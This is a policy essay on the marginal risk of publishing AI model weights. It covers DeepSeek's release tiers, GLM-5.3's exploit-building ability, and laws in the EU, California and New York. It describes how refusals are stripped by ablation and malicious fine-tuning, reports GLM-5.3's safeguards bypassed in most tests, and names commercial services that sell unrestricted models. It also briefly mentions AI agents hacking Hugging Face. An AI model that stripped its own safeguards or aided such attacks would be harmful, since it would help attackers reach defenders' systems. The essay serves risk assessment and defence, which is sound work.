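Suppose attackers would carry out 100 successful break-ins a year with existing tools, and 104 if the new model were also available. The marginal risk of releasing the model is then four break-ins a year, even if attackers use it for 60 of the 104. Counting every misuse of a released model therefore overstates the effect of releasing it.

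The result depends heavily on what goes into S. A stronger model that only a few trusted companies can use doesn't belong in S, because criminals can't use it. A hosted model belongs there only to the extent that attackers can get past its guardrails.

Small additions also accumulate. If ten developers each release a model that adds four break-ins, the total rises by 40, though each can truthfully say that its own release changed little. Once one developer has published a much stronger model, competitors can match it while adding almost no further risk. The same reasoning applies to benefits, because if attackers could have managed with an older open model, many defenders could have too.

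### Testing the model an attacker would have

To estimate marginal risk before a release, a developer has to test the model in the form attackers would use. This means removing both the guardrails and the refusals trained into the weights.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much dangerous biological, chemical and hacking ability those refusals hide. It compared what Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion weights offered a user before and after their refusals were removed by fine-tuning or refusal ablation. The difference, which the paper calls the safety gap, grew with model size.

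Removing refusals from a large model can matter more than removing them from a small one, even if it is no easier to do. Suppose a small model can do 10 percent of a set of harmful tasks, a large one can do 60 percent, and both comply with one request in ten. If refusals are unrelated to difficulty, users get 1 percent of the tasks done with the small model and 6 percent with the large one. Without refusals, they get 10 and 60 percent, an increase of 9 points for the small model and 54 for the large one.

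OpenAI went further before it published gpt-oss in August 2025, fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible at causing harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes this procedure and calls it malicious fine-tuning. For biology, OpenAI's researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking contests in which a model has to break into a practice system.

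The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

This is a much harder test than removing guardrails, but "worst case" overstates it, because OpenAI could only try the training data and tools it had in 2025. A model that can't complete an attack by itself today may be able to next year with better software around it. The result is best read as a lower limit on what skilled people could eventually get the model to do.

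DeepSeek's new policy, published in summary on 3 December 2026, requires what it calls guardrail-free testing. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) both say that if DeepSeek plans to publish a model's weights, it tests the model a second time with the service-layer protections switched off. By these accounts, "guardrail-free" means without the filters around the model, and the testing doesn't include ablating the refusal direction or fine-tuning the model to comply.

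The same limit applies to Concordia AI's tests, which went through an API, the interface that lets a customer's software send requests. Someone with only that access can't edit weights. DeepSeek could run the stronger test itself, since it holds the weights and refusal ablation takes little compute.

| What the tester removes or adds | Whose situation the test resembles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A customer of the hosted service | Concordia AI's tests with guardrails |
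| Removes guardrails | Someone who downloads the weights and leaves them alone | Concordia AI's tests without guardrails |
| Removes guardrails and refusals | Someone who downloads an abliterated copy | *The Safety Gap Toolkit* |
| Removes both and adds training on harmful tasks | A skilled attacker with time and data | OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss |

Testers can still measure a model's ability without removing its refusals if they watch for them. Concordia AI audited its logs for refusals that could have made the model look less capable than it was. But if a model refuses the most dangerous tasks, testers have no direct evidence of how well it would do them.

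### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek approves a model separately for hosting on its website and for release as a download. It compares each candidate with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading models that developers offer only through controlled access. It makes these comparisons separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people could no longer reliably steer, change or shut down the model. A model with mediocre overall scores can therefore rank in the top tier for hacking.

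| Tier | Result in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier group | A red-line analysis, safety measures, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the frontier group | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

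A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable in any circumstances. For L2 models, 程 reports that DeepSeek prioritizes measures that still work after release. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data may be one such measure for some subjects, but no method yet makes refusals survive both fine-tuning and ablation.

The tiers turn marginal risk into a rule, which lets risk build up through small steps. Suppose the strongest open model scores 50 on a measure of hacking ability and the red line is 60. A competitor then publishes a model that scores 65. DeepSeek's next model scores 64, which is past the red line and would have put it in L2 or L3 a week earlier, but it now falls in L1. Two other checks might stop the release. DeepSeek's risk estimates record each release's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one, and DeepSeek promises not to go ahead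 if the remaining risk is unacceptable. However, the formal red-line analysis begins only at L2.

Much also depends on judgment because DeepSeek sets no fixed numerical limits, and it doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model. The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), they come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. DeepSeek separates the people who evaluate models from those who manage releases, which should help, but several committee members work for teams that want their model released.

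Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 was less capable than the best open-weight models in every area it tested. That result would point to L1 throughout. The comparison included GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for only about three months.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, announced its model GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that only trusted partners could use it at first. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation and then published them.

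Outside evaluators soon confirmed that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at hacking. In September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October the security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that this was Irregular's best result from an openly available model, though it still trailed the leading models.

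The most detailed study, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. Vonk (2026) sets out the figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. In 410 attempts on known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit, a working attack on a software flaw, 50 times (12.2 percent) and Mythos Preview 56 times (13.7 percent), a difference that chance could easily produce. On a second test, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 percent of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6 percent. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, scored zero.

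A 12 percent success rate understates the risk, because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, ten of them would give about a 72 percent chance of at least one success. They probably aren't, since some bugs are much harder to exploit than others, so the chance of success in ten attempts on a particular bug could be close to zero or close to one.

Anthropic's researchers left GLM-5.3 working on a local copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

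Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on safeguarded Claude models, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because Anthropic hosts Claude and can put filters around it that Z.ai could not have attached to a download. Even if GLM-5.3's refusals had been much better, they would not have lasted long. Vonk puts the cost of removing the model's safeguards at about $1,200, and the altered model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

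For the release decision, GLM-5.3's hacking ability mattered more than how often it refused. Two weeks of evaluation was enough to measure that ability but gave defenders little time to prepare. The release appears to add substantial risk beyond that of the models criminals could already download, because GLM-5.3 succeeded where the earlier open model had failed. Anthropic sells competing models and had chosen to restrict its own, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the tests by Irregular and the US government point to it too.

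By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, credits this point to Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects. Lambert argues that it weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is short, and attacks with a self-run model are hard to attribute because only the attacker has the logs. When a company hosts a model, it can search its logs for an attacker's requests.

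### Unlocked models as a product

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. Many of these are probably small models or repackaged versions of the same one, so the count is better evidence that the technique is easy than that many dangerous systems exist. GLM-5.3 is among the models that people have altered and uploaded.

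Hugging Face forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it for offensive hacking. The same uploader still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, which refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed the one version and kept others.

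That line is hard to draw by inspecting the weights. Refusal ablation doesn't teach a model to hack, so a file meant for attackers can be identical to one meant for a security tester. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the ablation tool Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model into "an answering machine" and nothing more. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves but distinguished this from mass distribution. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 work popularized the technique, said he felt torn.

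Woodward's distinction matters for marginal risk because a ready-made ablated copy gives an expert almost nothing but helps people with little skill a great deal, and there are many more of them. If platforms removed these copies, casual users would need more effort to get an ablated model, but anyone who can run an ablation tool would be unaffected.

Hosted services reduce the effort further because their customers don't need powerful hardware either. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes one called Abliteration.ai. According to its sales page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, the service offers an altered GLM-5.3 to security testers, content moderators, researchers and defence contractors, and lets corporate customers add their own rules and audits.

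A service like this is easier to control than a download, because its operator can see requests and refuse customers, and a court could shut it down. But the company advertises on the same sales page that it keeps no customer data by default, which would leave investigators little to examine. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* sends requests for an altered GLM-5.3 to several providers and switches automatically between them, so closing one provider would barely interrupt AllModels' customers.

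Users of altered models also take a risk, because whoever removed the refusals could have added a backdoor to the same file. A company that downloads an abliterated model for security work therefore faces a similar risk to one that installs a stranger's adapter.

### Does the benefit require the weights?

DeepSeek's policy lists several reasons to publish weights. Researchers can study the models, companies can build on them, outsiders can check how they behave, and organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Open models also reduce dependence on a few providers. Supporters of open models also defended the practice in a public letter in July 2026.

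Releasing weights benefits research. Arditi and colleagues could find refusal directions in 13 models only because they had the weights, and almost every experiment on defending against steering or ablation also depends on open models. A developer could give selected researchers similar access to a proprietary model, but it would then choose who could examine its product.

Local use matters for reasons besides price. Vonk, who usually argues for running models at home, points out that nobody can take away, reprice or quietly change a model on the user's own machine. That is valuable to a hospital with confidential records or a company worried about an intruder at its provider. The same lack of outside control makes a harmful release permanent.

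The strongest case for releasing weights concerns defence against hackers. Hugging Face, which AI agents hacked earlier in 2026, used an open model to respond to an intrusion. Someone investigating a break-in has to analyse attack code, which a hosted model may refuse to discuss because hackers ask many of the same questions. The investigator also may not want to send stolen credentials to an outside provider. A local model avoids both problems.

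Open models can also find flaws before attackers do. Z.ai said GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that some had existed for about 40 years.

But defenders don't always need the weights for this. With restricted access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. The two counts aren't directly comparable because they cover different software over different periods, but they do show that a developer can deliver much of the defensive benefit without publishing the weights. Restricted access doesn't help defenders the developer leaves out, such as a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program.

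After finding a flaw, a defender still has to write a patch and get everyone to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. A powerful open model therefore favours defenders most where software updates itself quickly, and attackers where old equipment stays in use for years. If releasing a model turns out badly, it may harm people who didn't benefit from it, and the developer can't undo the release.

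### What the law requires

None of the three main laws that bear on this decision forbids publishing weights. They require some developers to assess risks, disclose how they manage those risks and report serious incidents.

The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models whether developers host them or publish the weights. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight and token, so a model with 100 billion weights active for each token exceeds that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

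Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers should get as much out of a model when testing it as realistic misusers could. For open weights, that would seem to include removing the model's refusals, so the code's standard is arguably stricter than DeepSeek's guardrail-free test.

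These duties rarely apply to people who later alter a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training, and refusal ablation uses a tiny fraction of that amount.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It applies to open releases because its definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from theft and unauthorised changes.

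Under the same law, tampering with a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. An intruder who made a hosted model favour one brand would not trigger the duty to report. Someone who legally downloaded a model and removed its refusals would not trigger it either, because that person had permission to change the model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It also requires them to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. These laws make release decisions more visible to the public but leave them almost entirely to the developer.

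### Four kinds of access

| Choice | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do | What happens if someone steals the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Run, study and change their own copies | Publish new versions and warnings | Nothing changes, because the weights are public |
| Staged release | Use the model if they are chosen partners, and download it later | Cancel the later stages | Defenders lose the rest of their head start |
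| Hosted access | Send requests, subject to guardrails | Filter, investigate, repair and withdraw | The thief gets a copy without guardrails |
| Withholding | Nothing | Keep studying the model, or delete it | The thief gets abilities that outsiders may not have prepared for |

Staging a release lets the developer learn more before taking a step it can't undo. Suppose a release has a 5 percent chance of causing net harm of 100 units, and a trial with partners would reveal the danger half the time. The trial then prevents 2.5 units of harm on average. If users lose one unit of benefit for each month of delay, a trial of up to two and a half months is worthwhile. The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why two weeks may be too short for a model with new abilities and unnecessarily long for one that only matches models people can already download.

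A trial with trusted partners works only if they test what the model does without refusals, and the developer must let them remove the refusals to do so. Companies that only use the model for its intended purpose will find ordinary faults but won't learn how it behaves without refusals. Giving partners the weights, rather than API access, also creates more places from which the weights could be stolen.

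Hosting protects against misuse only as long as the weights stay secret. Suppose full release would cause 100 units of harm, misuse through a guarded service would cause 10, and a thief has a 20 percent chance of leaking the weights to everyone. The expected harm from hosting is 10 + 0.2 × 100, or 30 units. That is far below 100, but two thirds of it comes from theft. Under these assumptions, halving the chance of a leak would prevent as much harm as a perfect guardrail would.

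程 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in early December that they would slow down to strengthen their weight security and alignment work. DeepSeek's policy also covers theft, which matters for models it hosts but does not publish.

A thief doesn't always leak stolen model weights. A state might keep them to itself, which would limit the number of attackers but leave the model with an attacker that has unusual skill and money. The public would get none of the benefits of an open release, and defenders might not know they needed to prepare.

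Withholding a model reduces the number of machines that hold its weights, and so the number of ways an attacker can reach them. It doesn't remove the risk, because the developer's staff may still use the model every day. An unreleased model may also be more dangerous to lose than a finished one, since a thief could get a version from before its safety training and wouldn't have to remove refusals. The attackers at Fireworks, for example, reached customers' unfinished weights.

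A developer that never intends to release a model's weights therefore still has reason to test the model as if they were public, with its guardrails and refusals removed. The results would show how much harm a theft could do, and so how much the developer should spend to prevent one.
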